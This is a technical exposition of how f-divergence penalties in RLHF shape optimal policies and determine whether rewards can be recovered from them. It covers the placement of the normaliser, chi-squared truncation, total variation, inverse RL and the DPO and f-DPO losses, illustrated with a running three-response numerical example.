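The solution is λ ≈ 1.654, which gives π* ≈ (0.764, 0.181, 0.055). The worst response is more than three times as likely under this policy as under the reverse KL optimum of (0.806, 0.178, 0.016).

The equation for λ has two other solutions, but both give invalid probabilities. At λ ≈ 0.196, for example, the three terms sum to 1, but A's "probability" is −0.62 and B's is 1.53. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), which studies training on a weighted sum of two rewards, gives a general rule for excluding such solutions. If f' approaches a finite limit as the density ratio grows, λ must exceed the highest reward minus β times that limit. The limit is 0 for forward KL, so λ must be above 1 here. For Jensen-Shannon it is log 2, so λ must be above 0.31. Within the allowed range, raising λ lowers every probability, so only one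 value makes them sum to 1, and a simple numerical search can find it.

A language model has far too many possible responses for us to calculate this sum. We don't need it to find reward differences, because λ is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels when we subtract.

### Where the normaliser belongs

Under reverse KL, we can compute an unnormalised weight for each response and then divide by the total, Z(x). It is tempting to do the same for other penalties, and Wang and colleagues first write the general optimum as

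π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) (f')⁻¹(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

They then solve this for the reward, which gives r = β f'(Z(x)ρ). Under reverse KL, Z(x) becomes an additive constant and cancels in reward differences, but under other penalties it does not. They treat this as a practical obstacle, since estimating Z(x) requires many samples, and instead use the formula with λ inside the inverse function.

More basically, the first formula generally doesn't satisfy the KKT conditions. Under forward KL it fails on the running example, because B's reward of 0 leads to a division by zero. Lowering all three rewards by 2 gives (−1, −2, −4), and the formula then produces the policy (0.714, 0.214, 0.071). Lowering them by 3 instead produces (0.641, 0.256, 0.103). The two sets of rewards differ only by a constant, so they have the same optimal policy, (0.764, 0.181, 0.055), which neither answer matches. Under forward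 KL, dividing by Z has the same effect as multiplying the reward gaps by Z, which is 0.7 after the first shift and 0.39 after the second. The formula is correct only if the level of the rewards makes Z equal to 1.

Because λ is inside the inverse function, the policy depends on the rewards through the differences r − λ. Adding a constant c to every reward raises λ by c, so these differences and the policy stay the same.

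The two formulas agree under reverse KL because the inverse of its derivative is an exponential function, (f')⁻¹(s) = exp(s − 1). Subtracting λ/β from the exponent is the same as dividing by exp(λ/β). Only exponential functions turn subtraction into division, so reverse KL, up to its scale, is the only penalty for which an outside normaliser gives the right policy at every reward level.

### How the condition on the penalty became exact

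For a smooth f, subtracting the KKT conditions of two responses in use gives the earlier formula for their reward gap:

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β[f'(ρ(y₁)) − f'(ρ(y₂))].

In the forward KL solution, the density ratios of A and B are 1.528 and 0.604. The formula gives a reward gap of 1/0.604 − 1/1.528 = 1, matching the true gap. Because the formula divides by these ratios, an observer can recover every reward difference at a prompt only if the optimal policy gives every response a positive probability.

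Wang and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that f' is invertible and that zero lies outside its domain. No density ratio can then be zero, so by complementary slackness every ν(y) must be zero. Reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon all qualify. So do the α-divergences, with f'(u) = (1 − u^(−α))/α for α between 0 and 1, which range from reverse KL to forward KL. For a smooth convex f, f' is undefined at zero exactly when the slope of f there is −∞.

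Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, drop the requirements that f be convex and f' be invertible. They show that a penalty allows training directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, exactly when every optimal policy gives every response positive probability, for every reward, every full-support π_ref and every β. If f is continuous, has a continuous derivative at all positive arguments, and its slope has a limit, finite or infinite, at zero, then this condition holds exactly when that limit is −∞.

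The condition is sufficient because moving a small enough amount of probability to an unused response always improves the score. This is also why B kept some probability under reverse KL in the running example. The argument compares only two policies and does not use convexity.

For the other direction, Pipano and colleagues construct a counterexample for any penalty with a finite slope at zero. They take a uniform reference policy and give one response a high reward and the rest 0. If the gap is large enough, the optimal policy always gives the high-reward response.

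The full theorem also covers functions whose slope oscillates near zero without approaching a limit. If f(0) is infinite, as under forward KL, no optimal policy gives any response zero probability. If f(0) is finite, the test is whether the ratio (f(t) − f(0))/t takes arbitrarily low values as t approaches zero. It doesn't have to be low for every small t, because a policy is not optimal if even one shift of probability improves the objective.

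The necessity result concerns guarantees across all problems. In a particular problem, a penalty with a finite slope at zero can still have an optimal policy without zeros if the reward gaps are small, and an observer can then recover all the gaps. Without the condition, substituting the policy for the reward no longer works in general, but *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* still gives an explicit optimal policy for strictly convex penalties with a finite slope, with some probabilities cut off at zero. Pipano and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that without the condition "the optimization problem will become intractable".

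Identifiability also depends on whether the penalty is smooth. The sum of reverse KL and total variation, f(u) = u log u + ½|u − 1|, has slope −∞ at zero, so every response keeps some probability, but f' jumps from ½ to 3/2 at a ratio of 1. As a result, π_ref is optimal for every reward whose values at a prompt lie within β of one another, and an observer who sees an unchanged policy learns only that the gaps are no larger than β.

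### One optimal policy or several

A slope of −∞ ensures that an observer can recover the reward differences from any policy that is optimal under a smooth penalty, but a reward may still have several optimal policies. Strict convexity of f rules this out because it makes J strictly concave, so a mixture of two different optimal policies would score higher than either.

The nonconvex function that Pipano and colleagues study in most detail, f(u) = ½(log u)², has only one of the two properties. Its derivative, (log u)/u, falls to −∞ as u approaches zero, but two different density ratios can have the same value of f' because the derivative rises until u = e (about 2.72) and then declines.

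If π_ref = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the rewards are (10, 10, 0) and β = 1, there are two optimal policies, about (0.705, 0.153, 0.142) and (0.153, 0.705, 0.142). Each favours one of the first two responses, even though both have the same reward and the same reference probability. An even split would give both responses density ratios above e, where f is concave, so shifting probability from one to the other lowers the total penalty.

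Under the first of these policies, the first response has a density ratio of 7.05 and the second has a ratio of 1.53, but (log u)/u is 0.277 at both. The calculated reward gap between them is therefore zero, which is correct, although an observer who saw this policy might conclude that the first response had a much higher reward. Either policy also gives the correct gap of 10 to the third response. Each policy identifies the reward up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, but the reward doesn't determine which policy training will reach.

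Whether the penalty is strictly convex affects reproducibility. If it is, two ideal training runs with the same reward must reach the same policy, so a difference between their policies indicates imperfect optimisation. Under a nonconvex penalty, the policies could favour different answers even if both runs optimised perfectly.

### Mixing KL into chi-squared

The chi-squared penalty has a finite slope at zero, so optimising with it can reduce a response's probability to zero. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) still wanted to use it in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, because it grows faster than reverse KL when the policy moves far from the reference. They study a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons between responses from π_ref. Its scores are least reliable for responses that π_ref rarely produces. The density ratio π/π_ref, averaged over responses from the new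 policy π, measures how heavily π relies on such responses. This average is the chi-squared divergence up to a scale factor and an additive constant, so penalising one is equivalent to penalising the other.

They restore the missing property by adding reverse KL:

f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u, with f'(u) = u + log u.

For small ratios the logarithm dominates, and the slope at zero is −∞. For large ratios the linear term dominates. The inverse of f' is W(exp(s)), where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of w·exp(w), so the optimal policy is

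π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) W(exp((r(x,y) − λ(x))/β)).

In the running example, this gives the policy (0.696, 0.260, 0.045). The function f is strictly convex, so the policy is unique and an observer can recover every reward difference from it.

The KL term in the penalty sets the lower limit on the density ratio, and the other term reduces the upper limit. If rewards lie between 0 and R, Huang and colleagues show that the ratio is at most 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. Under reverse KL alone, it can be as large as about exp(R/β). The lower limit is about exp(−R/β) in both cases.

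Their statistical guarantee holds for any positive weight γ up to 1 on the KL term, which changes f' to u + γ log u. They say that the policy can validly be substituted for the reward whenever γ is positive. This is right in exact mathematics, but a small γ makes low rewards very hard to recover. In the running example, C has a probability of 0.045 when γ = 1, about one in four million when γ = 0.1, and less than 10⁻⁶⁰ when γ = 0.01. A computer can store the logarithm of such a number, but a training run that learns from its own samples would never generate C, so nothing would correct its probability. In practice, a penalty with a very small γ probably makes the same rewards unrecoverable as pure chi-squared does.

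### How differently these penalties behave

Penalties that satisfy the slope condition can still lead to very different policies. The table below gives the optimal policy for the running example, with β = 1 throughout. The fourth column gives C's probability if its reward were −20 instead of −2. The last column gives a response's probability after training in a separate case, where its reference probability is one in a million and the other responses all have the same reward, 10 lower than its own.

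| Penalty | Inverse of f' | Optimal policy | C at reward −20 | Rare response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | exp(s − 1) | (0.806, 0.178, 0.016) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.2% |
| Jensen-Shannon | exp(s)/(2 − exp(s)) | (0.900, 0.093, 0.007) | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Over 99.9% |
| α-divergence, α = ½ | 1/(1 − s/2)² | (0.784, 0.178, 0.038) | 0.002 | 96% |
| Forward KL | −1/s | (0.764, 0.181, 0.055) | 0.009 | 90% |
| Mixed chi-squared | W(exp(s)) | (0.696, 0.260, 0.045) | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0009% |

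For a given β, some penalties are stronger than others. For small changes to the policy, the strength is proportional to the second derivative of f at 1, which is ½ for Jensen-Shannon, 2 for mixed chi-squared and 1 for the other three. This partly explains why the Jensen-Shannon policy in the third column is the most concentrated and the mixed chi-squared policy the least.

Forward KL preserves bad responses well because its density ratios fall roughly in inverse proportion to the reward gap, instead of exponentially. An observer could estimate C's reward by sampling from the forward KL policy, whereas C would appear about once in four billion samples under reverse KL. The drawback is that when a terrible answer is possible, the model gives it almost 1 per cent of the time.

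Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon do little to restrain a rare response with a very high score, because their f' approaches a finite limit as the density ratio grows. A large enough reward gap can therefore always outweigh the penalty. If the high score is an error in the reward model, the optimal policy under forward KL produces that response nine times out of ten, while under mixed chi-squared the response remains very rare. The slope of f at zero determines whether an observer can recover the reward, but it does not prevent the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors.

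The choice of penalty also affects how easily a model trains. Wang and colleagues found that PPO became unstable when they included forward KL or Jensen-Shannon in the reward for each response. They attribute this to the much wider range of values these penalties take, which makes the expected reward hard to learn. Treating the penalty as a separate term in the loss worked better. They also estimated the divergence by averaging f(ρ) − f'(1)(ρ − 1) over samples from π_ref. The second term averages to zero, so including it makes the estimate less noisy without biasing it.

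### Using the invariance to learn from comparisons

Wu and colleagues use the prompt-only shift as a step in a proof about a learner that doesn't know the reward. In each of T rounds, the learner receives a prompt, generates two responses, observes which one an annotator prefers, and updates its reward estimate and its policy. Its regret is the sum over all rounds of J(π*) − J(π_t), where π* is the best policy and π_t is the learner's policy in round t.

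Their first algorithm is optimistic, in that it adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses about which it is uncertain, so that it tries them. They prove that its regret grows no faster than log T for every penalty that meets the conditions of Wang and colleagues. The proof starts from a bound on the shortfall. If the estimated reward r is at least as high as the true reward r* for every response, and π_r is the optimal policy for r, then

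J(π*) − J(π_r) ≤ (C/β) E[(r*(x,y) − r(x,y))²],

where the average is over prompts and responses from π_r, and C is a constant that depends on the penalty. The error enters as a square because J is flat at its maximum, so small errors in the reward have very little effect. With typical errors of about 1/√t after t comparisons, the shortfall in round t is about 1/t, and adding these up over T rounds gives roughly log T.

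Comparisons don't determine the level of the reward. In the running example, a learner might estimate (6, 5, 3) instead of (1, 0, −2). Every estimate is 5 too high and the average squared error is 25, but the resulting policy is optimal. More comparisons would not reduce this error, so the bound would be useless.

In their proof, Wu and colleagues therefore shift the estimated reward by subtracting its average error at each prompt over the responses used for comparison. The shift doesn't depend on the response being scored, so the optimal policy and its score stay the same. The remaining error is in reward differences, and comparisons do reduce it. In the example, this error is zero. The learner couldn't calculate the shift, because it involves the true reward, but only the proof uses it.

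The constant C measures how sensitive the optimal policy is to the reward. The proportional change in a density ratio ρ per unit change in (r − λ)/β is 1/(ρ f''(ρ)), where f'' is the second derivative of f. C is the largest value of this rate over all candidate rewards and responses. For reverse KL, the rate is always 1. For Wu and colleagues' version of mixed chi-squared, f(u) = (u − 1)² + u log u, it is 1/(1 + 2ρ), which is always below 1. For forward KL, it is ρ, so C is at least 1.

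Forward KL's constant C can be much larger than 1. In the running example, A's density ratio is 1.53, so C is at least that. Wu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so with β = 0.1 a response could have a reward advantage of 10β, as the rare response in the table does. Its density ratio under forward KL would be about 900,000, and C would be at least as large. The regret would still grow only logarithmically, but the bound would be too loose to be useful for a realistic training run.

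A second algorithm uses the sensitivity to decide which responses to compare. If a response's probability barely changes with its estimated reward, an error in that reward does little damage, so more data on that response would be of little use. The algorithm samples responses in proportion to their probability under the current policy multiplied by their sensitivity. Under reverse KL, this distribution is the current policy. Because an early error could make an important response look insensitive, the algorithm also compares responses from two other distributions, one tilted towards high estimated rewards and the other towards low ones. This avoids the heavy computation that the uncertainty bonus requires. For large T, the shortfall of the final policy is of order 1/T. The bound contains a second constant, M, which averages the sensitivity over the policy's responses instead of taking the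 maximum. M is also 1 for reverse KL, below 1 for mixed chi-squared and at least 1 for forward KL. In the running example, the forward KL average is 1.29.

To test the algorithms, Wu and colleagues simulated a small problem with 10 possible responses. They represented each prompt and response by five random numbers between 0 and 1, and the reward depended on a 5 × 5 matrix, so the learner had 25 parameters to estimate. They solved for λ numerically and repeated each run five times. Both algorithms converged, and the sensitivity-based one did better. Sampling from the policy that was optimal for the current estimate was also competitive, probably because that policy is random enough to explore by itself.

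Shortfalls were smaller under mixed chi-squared and under the sum of reverse and forward KL, for which the sensitivity is ρ/(1 + ρ), than under reverse KL alone. The paper presents this as support for its theory, since both penalties have constants below 1. But near the reference policy, at equal β, this version of mixed chi-squared is three times as strong as reverse KL, and the sum is twice as strong. Raising β under reverse KL would also make the policy less sensitive and tighten the bound. Each shortfall is also measured against a different objective, so a smaller one doesn't mean that annotators would prefer the resulting responses. A fairer comparison would match the strength of the penalties and measure the true reward. The simulation did not include forward KL alone, for which the theory predicts the most trouble.

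## Penalties that can rule responses out

The chi-squared and total variation penalties have a finite slope at zero probability, so their optimal policies can give a response zero probability when the reward gap is large enough. An observer can then tell that the response's reward was low enough to rule it out, but not how low it was.

### The truncated optimum

At the optimum, every response in use has the net value λ(x). A response drops out when its net value at zero probability, r(x,y) − β f'(0), is below λ(x), so the cut-off for rewards is λ(x) + β f'(0). For strictly convex, differentiable penalties, *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* gives the full solution:

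π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) (f')⁻¹((r(x,y) − λ(x))/β) if r(x,y) > λ(x) + β f'(0), and 0 otherwise.

As before, λ is the one value that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The cut-off doesn't depend on which version of f we use, because adding k(u − 1) to f raises βf'(0) by βk and lowers λ by the same amount.

For chi-squared, f(u) = (u − 1)², so f'(0) = −2 and the solution is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) max(0, 1 + (r(x,y) − λ(x))/(2β)).

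If every response has positive probability, λ is the average reward under π_ref. The chi-squared penalty therefore keeps every response exactly when the lowest reward is less than 2β below that average. In the running example, with π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), r = (1, 0, −2) and β = 1, the average is 0.1. C's reward is 2.1 below it, which is more than 2β = 2, so the penalty rules C out. Without the cut-off, the formula would give C a probability of −0.01.

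Dropping C and solving again for A and B gives

0.5(1 + (1 − λ)/2) + 0.3(1 − λ/2) = 1,

so λ = 0.125 and π* = (0.71875, 0.28125, 0). The cut-off is 0.125 − 2 = −1.875, which is above C's reward, as it should be. With more responses, we can keep dropping the lowest scorer and recalculating λ until all the remaining rewards are above the cut-off.

### Changes that chi-squared ignores

The table shows how the optimal policy responds to C's reward, with the other rewards fixed and β = 1.

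| C's reward | Chi-squared | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0.675, 0.255, 0.070) | (0.784, 0.173, 0.042) |
| −1.5 | (0.700, 0.270, 0.030) | (0.798, 0.176, 0.026) |
| −1.875 | (0.719, 0.281, 0) | (0.804, 0.178, 0.018) |
| −2 | (0.719, 0.281, 0) | (0.806, 0.178, 0.016) |
| −4 | (0.719, 0.281, 0) | (0.817, 0.180, 0.002) |
| −20 | (0.719, 0.281, 0) | (0.819, 0.181, 2 × 10⁻¹⁰) |

Every reward for C at or below −1.875 gives the same policy under the chi-squared penalty. Under reverse KL, any reduction in C's reward changes the policy, and we can always recover C's reward relative to the others from the exact probabilities.

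This extra invariance depends on β. The rewards (1, 0, −2) and (1, 0, −20) share a chi-squared policy at β = 1, but at β = 2 the first gives (0.613, 0.293, 0.095) and the second (0.672, 0.328, 0). Under reverse KL, if the optimal policies for two rewards match at one β, they match at every β. Two reward models that lead to the same chi-squared policy may no longer do so after a change in β or in the reference policy.

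For the power divergences, which *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* also solves, the cut-off disappears as the penalty approaches reverse KL. Their derivative is f'(u) = (u^(a−1) − 1)/(a − 1) for a positive exponent a other than 1. The case a = 2 is half the chi-squared penalty used above, and reverse KL is the limit as a approaches 1. For a above 1, the slope at zero is −1/(a − 1). In the running example, C drops out when its reward falls to about −0.63 at a = 2, −1.56 at a = 1.5 and −9.5 at a = 1.1. C never drops out when a is 1 or below. A penalty with a just above 1 therefore behaves like reverse KL unless some rewards are extremely low.

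With a cut-off, the policy also may not reveal how much weight a developer gives to a second goal. Suppose a safety score is 0 for A and B and −1 for C, and the developer adds w times this score to the original reward. C's total reward is then −2 − w, which is below the cut-off for every positive w, so the chi-squared policy doesn't change with w. Under reverse KL, a larger w always makes C less likely. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* notes a related difficulty for its method, which searches for the weight that meets a minimum requirement on a second reward. If the penalty allows zero probabilities, the function the method minimises can be a straight line over a range of weights, so the guarantee of strong curvature proved for KL doesn't automatically carry over.

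### Total variation and the kink at 1

Total variation has f(u) = ½|u − 1|, and the penalty is β times the total probability the policy moves from some responses to others. Starting from π_ref, moving a small probability ε from one response to a better one raises the expected reward by ε times their reward gap and raises the penalty by βε. If the rewards at a prompt differ by at most β, no move improves the objective, so π_ref is optimal.

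The rewards in the running example span 3, so with β = 4 the optimal policy is the reference policy, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). This policy is also optimal for the rewards (0, 0, 0) and for (−2, 0, 1), which reverse the original ranking.

This ambiguity comes from the kink in f at a density ratio of 1 and affects responses with positive probability under the policy, whereas the finite slope at zero affects responses with zero probability. At β = 2, both ambiguities appear. C's reward is more than 2 below A's, so all of C's probability moves to A, while B keeps its reference probability. The policy is (0.7, 0.3, 0), and it stays optimal for any reward for B from −1 to 1 and any reward for C up to −1.

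Total variation is also not strictly convex, so a reward can have several optimal policies. At β = 1, moving probability from B to A raises the expected reward and the penalty by the same amount, so every policy on the line segment from (0.7, 0.3, 0) to (1, 0, 0) scores 0.5.

### The rewards consistent with a policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe every reward for which an observed policy is optimal, for general convex penalties. For a single prompt and a smooth f, their conditions reduce to

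r(x,y) = λ + β f'(ρ(y)) for each response in use,

r(x,y) ≤ λ + β f'(0) for each response not in use,

where λ can be any number. Changing λ is a prompt-only shift. The equalities fix all the reward gaps between responses in use, and the inequalities put an upper bound on each of the others.

For the chi-squared policy (0.71875, 0.28125, 0) with β = 1, the consistent rewards are (1 + c, c, t + c) for any c and any t up to −1.875. These rewards form a half-plane, whereas under reverse KL they form a line because only c is free. Each further unused response would add another free quantity with an upper bound. If a policy gave only a handful of the possible answers to a prompt, almost all the rewards at that prompt would have no lower bound.

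Where the penalty has a kink, the optimality condition allows a range of rewards instead of a single value. Under total variation, a response at its reference probability can have any reward from λ − β/2 to λ + β/2. Responses above their reference probability must all have the reward λ + β/2, which is the highest possible.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate the finite slope with two actions, with rewards 0 and 2. Under an entropy penalty, which is equivalent to reverse KL with a uniform reference policy, the optimal probabilities are about 0.12 and 0.88, and the gap of 2 can be recovered from them. If the penalty is instead half the sum of the squared probabilities, the optimal policy always takes the better action, as it would for any gap of at least 1. They conclude that rewards can be recovered up to the standard invariances because of entropy regularisation, and that this can fail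 under other penalties.

Identifiability can also fail under an entropy penalty if the policy must obey a hard limit. In another of their examples, the better action's probability cannot exceed 0.75. The policy reaches this limit for any reward gap of at least log 3, or about 1.10, so increasing the gap beyond that does not change the policy. The identifiability result for reverse KL therefore also assumes that no external constraint is stopping the policy from moving further.

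When the penalty is strictly convex, training on any reward in the consistent set, with the same β and π_ref, reproduces the policy. With total variation, it may not. For example, the policy halfway between (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (1, 0, 0) is optimal for the original rewards at β = 1, but training on those rewards could also produce either of those two policies.

### Preference losses without their derivation

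Methods that train a policy directly on comparisons replace the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model with β[f'(ρ(y₁)) − f'(ρ(y₂))]. With a finite slope at zero, this substitution can leave out part of the gap. If the optimal policy uses A but not C, the KKT conditions give

r(A) − r(C) = β[f'(ρ(A)) − f'(0)] + ν(C),

where ν(C) is the amount by which C's net value falls below λ. In the running example under chi-squared, the gap of 3 is made up of 2.875 from the policy and 0.125 from ν(C). If C's reward were −20, the gap would be 21, of which ν(C) would supply 18.125. The policy is the same in both cases, so no formula based on the policy alone can give both gaps. The condition that Pipano and colleagues place on penalties for direct training rests on this obstacle.

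A developer can still minimise the loss, but the resulting policy may not maximise the original objective. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, compare each pair in the running example equally often and supply unlimited data. Minimising the chi-squared version of the loss gives about (0.716, 0.284, 0), close to the optimum of (0.719, 0.281, 0). If C's reward falls to −20, minimising the loss gives about (0.696, 0.304, 0), although the optimum hasn't changed. Annotators now almost always prefer B to C. Because C's density ratio can't go below zero, the policy can fit this preference better only by raising B's ratio, which lowers A's probability.

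For total variation, the loss is hardly usable. Away from the kink, f' takes only two values, so at β = 1 the implied probability of preferring one response to another can only be 27, 50 or 73 per cent. Small changes to the policy almost never change the loss, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training.

A developer can still use a chi-squared penalty with a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues show that this two-stage method has strong statistical guarantees, and they add a KL term only because they prefer the simpler one-stage method.

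However, some theory for other penalties fails here. The regret bounds of Wu and colleagues require the policy's sensitivity to the reward to be bounded. For chi-squared, this sensitivity is 1/(2ρ), which grows without bound as a response approaches the cut-off. Wu and colleagues exclude both chi-squared and total variation from their analysis.

### The case for allowing zeros

Developers sometimes want the truncated policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes sampling from it when the model answers a prompt, with no further training. The procedure draws many responses from π_ref, scores them with a reward model and uses the scores to estimate the cut-off. It then draws fresh responses, rejects any that score at or below the cut-off, and accepts each of the others with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off.

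The paper defines chi-squared with f(u) = ½(u − 1)², which has the same effect as halving β in the formulas above. With β = 1, the cut-off in the running example becomes −0.625 and the target policy is (0.8125, 0.1875, 0). If 1 is the highest possible reward, the procedure always accepts A, accepts B 38 per cent of the time and always rejects C.

The chi-squared procedure is designed to avoid a weakness of best-of-n selection. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one is very good, but also that one scores highly only because the reward model is wrong. The paper proves that best-of-n can become arbitrarily worse, relative to a good policy, as n grows. For the chi-squared procedure with a fixed β, it proves a bound on this loss that holds for any number of samples. In the paper's experiments, the procedure's performance was essentially monotonic in the number of samples.

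Sampling from the chi-squared policy also takes less computation in the worst case than sampling from the reverse KL policy. Rejection sampling needs roughly as many draws per accepted sample as the largest density ratio. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, that ratio is at most 11 under the paper's version of chi-squared but can reach about 22,000 under reverse KL.

These results support a strong penalty on high density ratios more than they support giving responses zero probability. Mixed chi-squared limits high ratios in much the same way while keeping every response possible. Zero probabilities do help when some answers are unacceptable at any frequency, provided that the reward model scores those answers low enough. They also make the policy insensitive to some reward errors. This advantage is small here: if C's true reward is −2 and the reward model gives it −20, the chi-squared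 policy loses nothing, while the reverse KL policy loses about 0.016 on its own objective.

If the policy is used as trained, the missing information concerns only answers that users never see. It matters more if the developer later reuses the reward. Someone who recovers a reward from the chi-squared policy can't tell whether C was slightly too poor to keep or disastrous, and we saw that this difference affects the policy at β = 2.

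Zero probabilities can also make a mistake permanent. If the reward model wrongly scores a good answer below the cut-off, the policy never produces it, so comparisons between the policy's own answers can't reveal the error. If the developer then uses this policy as the reference for another round of chi-squared training, giving the answer any probability would make the penalty infinite, so the answer stays excluded even if a new reward model scores it correctly. Reverse KL would leave the answer some probability after the first round, however small.

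## Rewards learned from pairwise comparisons

We can calculate reward gaps directly from annotators' preferences. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap gives

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = log(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the probability that annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ at prompt x. The right-hand side is the log-odds of the preference. In the running example, annotators prefer A to B 73.1 per cent of the time, and log(0.731/0.269) is 1, the true gap.

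Unlimited comparisons therefore determine the reward up to a prompt-only shift, which matches what reverse KL training uses.

### What the match requires

The log-odds formula assumes that we know how noisy the annotators are. Suppose their errors are twice as large as Bradley-Terry assumes, so that the preference probability is σ of half the reward gap. They then prefer A to B only 62 per cent of the time, and the usual formula gives a gap of 0.5 instead of 1. The learned reward is (0.5, 0, −1) up to a shift. Training on it with β = 1 gives the policy (0.688, 0.250, 0.061), which is the optimum for the true reward at β = 2, so a mistake about the noise level has the same effect as a mistake about β. We can't detect it however many comparisons we collect, as we saw for reward models that learn a standard deviation for each response.

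The shape of the noise is testable to some extent. If the difference between two annotation errors followed a standard normal distribution instead, preference rates of 73.1 per cent for A over B and 88.1 per cent for B over C would imply reward gaps of 0.62 and 1.18. Annotators would then prefer A to C 96.4 per cent of the time, whereas Bradley-Terry predicts 95.3 per cent. Distinguishing between these two rates would take thousands of labels on a single pair.

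Comparisons must also link all the responses to a prompt. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states this condition using a graph in which each response is a point and a line joins any two responses that annotators compared. If the graph is connected, adding the reward gaps along a path gives the gap between any two responses, so comparing A with B and B with C is enough for the running example. If the graph splits into separate groups, each group's rewards can shift up or down independently of the others, which changes the optimal policy.

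Preference datasets usually contain one pair of responses per prompt, so almost all possible responses appear in no comparison. The reward model has to generalise to score them. In the linear model that Liu, Shi and Sun describe, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, and fitting it to comparisons is a logistic regression on feature differences. A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels, so its weight is not identifiable. The other weights are identifiable if the feature differences in the data vary in enough independent directions. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model supplies 4,096 features, so identifying all their weights takes at least that many comparisons. The fitted weights then determine reward gaps for pairs no annotator saw, but only if the reward is linear in those features.

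Finally, preferences must not be deterministic. If annotators always preferred A to B, the log-odds would be infinite and we could infer only that the gap is very large. Small samples often look deterministic even when the preferences are not. In the running example, there is a 78 per cent chance that five annotators comparing A with C all choose A, and when they do, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated gap grows. For a given prompt, a finite best estimate exists only if we cannot split the responses into two groups where every recorded comparison between the groups went the same way. A prompt with one comparison and one label therefore never has a finite best estimate.

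Even when the labels are not unanimous, large gaps take many labels to measure. Estimating a gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 500 labels if the gap is 1, 2,200 if it is 3 and 2.2 million if it is 10. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* cites a general error bound for learning from comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. It proves that accurate ratings of how much better one response is than the other can remove this dependence.

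### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on the match between the two equivalence classes. Rafailov and colleagues build it on the two lemmas already described, which state that adding a function of the prompt alone to the reward changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy under reverse KL.

The first lemma also covers full rankings under the Plackett-Luce model, in which the annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to exp(r), then picks again from the remaining responses. In the running example, the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.705 × 0.881, or 62 per cent. A shift multiplies every exp(r) by the same factor, which cancels in the probability of each pick.

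Their theorem then establishes that every equivalence class contains a reward of the form

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

for some policy π. To find it, take any reward in the class and subtract β log Z(x). This is a prompt-only shift, so the result stays in the class, and by the formula for the optimal policy it equals β log ρ for that policy. The theorem needs only mild conditions, chiefly that π_ref gives every response positive probability.

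In the running example, β log Z is 0.522, so (1, 0, −2) becomes (0.478, −0.522, −2.522). The gaps are still 1 and 2. Only one member of each class has this form, because it must satisfy

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) = 1,

and any further shift would break the equation. The choice depends on β as well as on the reward. With β = 2, the selected member is (0.639, −0.361, −2.361). The level of this "implicit reward" is therefore a product of the normalisation. A score of zero means that training left the response's probability unchanged, whatever annotators think of it.

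Substituting β log ρ for the reward in the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives the DPO loss,

L = −E[log σ(β log ρ(y_w) − β log ρ(y_l))],

where y_w is the response the annotator preferred, y_l is the one the annotator rejected, and the average is over the dataset. Minimising this loss is ordinary supervised learning. Each step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a weight of σ(β log ρ(y_l) − β log ρ(y_w)). The weight is ½ at the start of training, rises for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly and falls for pairs it already separates well. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

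With ideal data, a flexible enough policy and perfect optimisation, DPO reaches the same policy as training a reward model and then maximising it under the KL penalty. The log-odds fix every ratio between the values of ρ, and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 fixes their scale. Flexibility matters because a policy class that can't represent the optimum for some reward can't represent that reward's equivalence class.

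Measured differences between the methods therefore reflect departures from the ideal case. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. Rafailov and colleagues attribute part of PPO's difficulty to which reward in the equivalence class it uses. Subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward doesn't change the optimum, but leaving the term in can make the policy gradient very noisy, so PPO needs a learned baseline to remove it. DPO doesn't need one because its form of the reward already includes the subtraction.

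### The same comparisons under other penalties

For the penalties that keep every response possible, Wang and colleagues replace log ρ with f'(ρ), which gives the f-DPO loss,

L = −E[log σ(β f'(ρ(y_w)) − β f'(ρ(y_l)))].

Each penalty selects a different member of the equivalence class, the one for which the multiplier λ(x) is zero. In the running example, forward KL selects (−0.654, −1.654, −3.654), which has the same gaps as before. These rewards are all negative because −1/ρ is always negative. All these losses can fit the comparisons equally well, but they turn the same fitted gaps into different policies.

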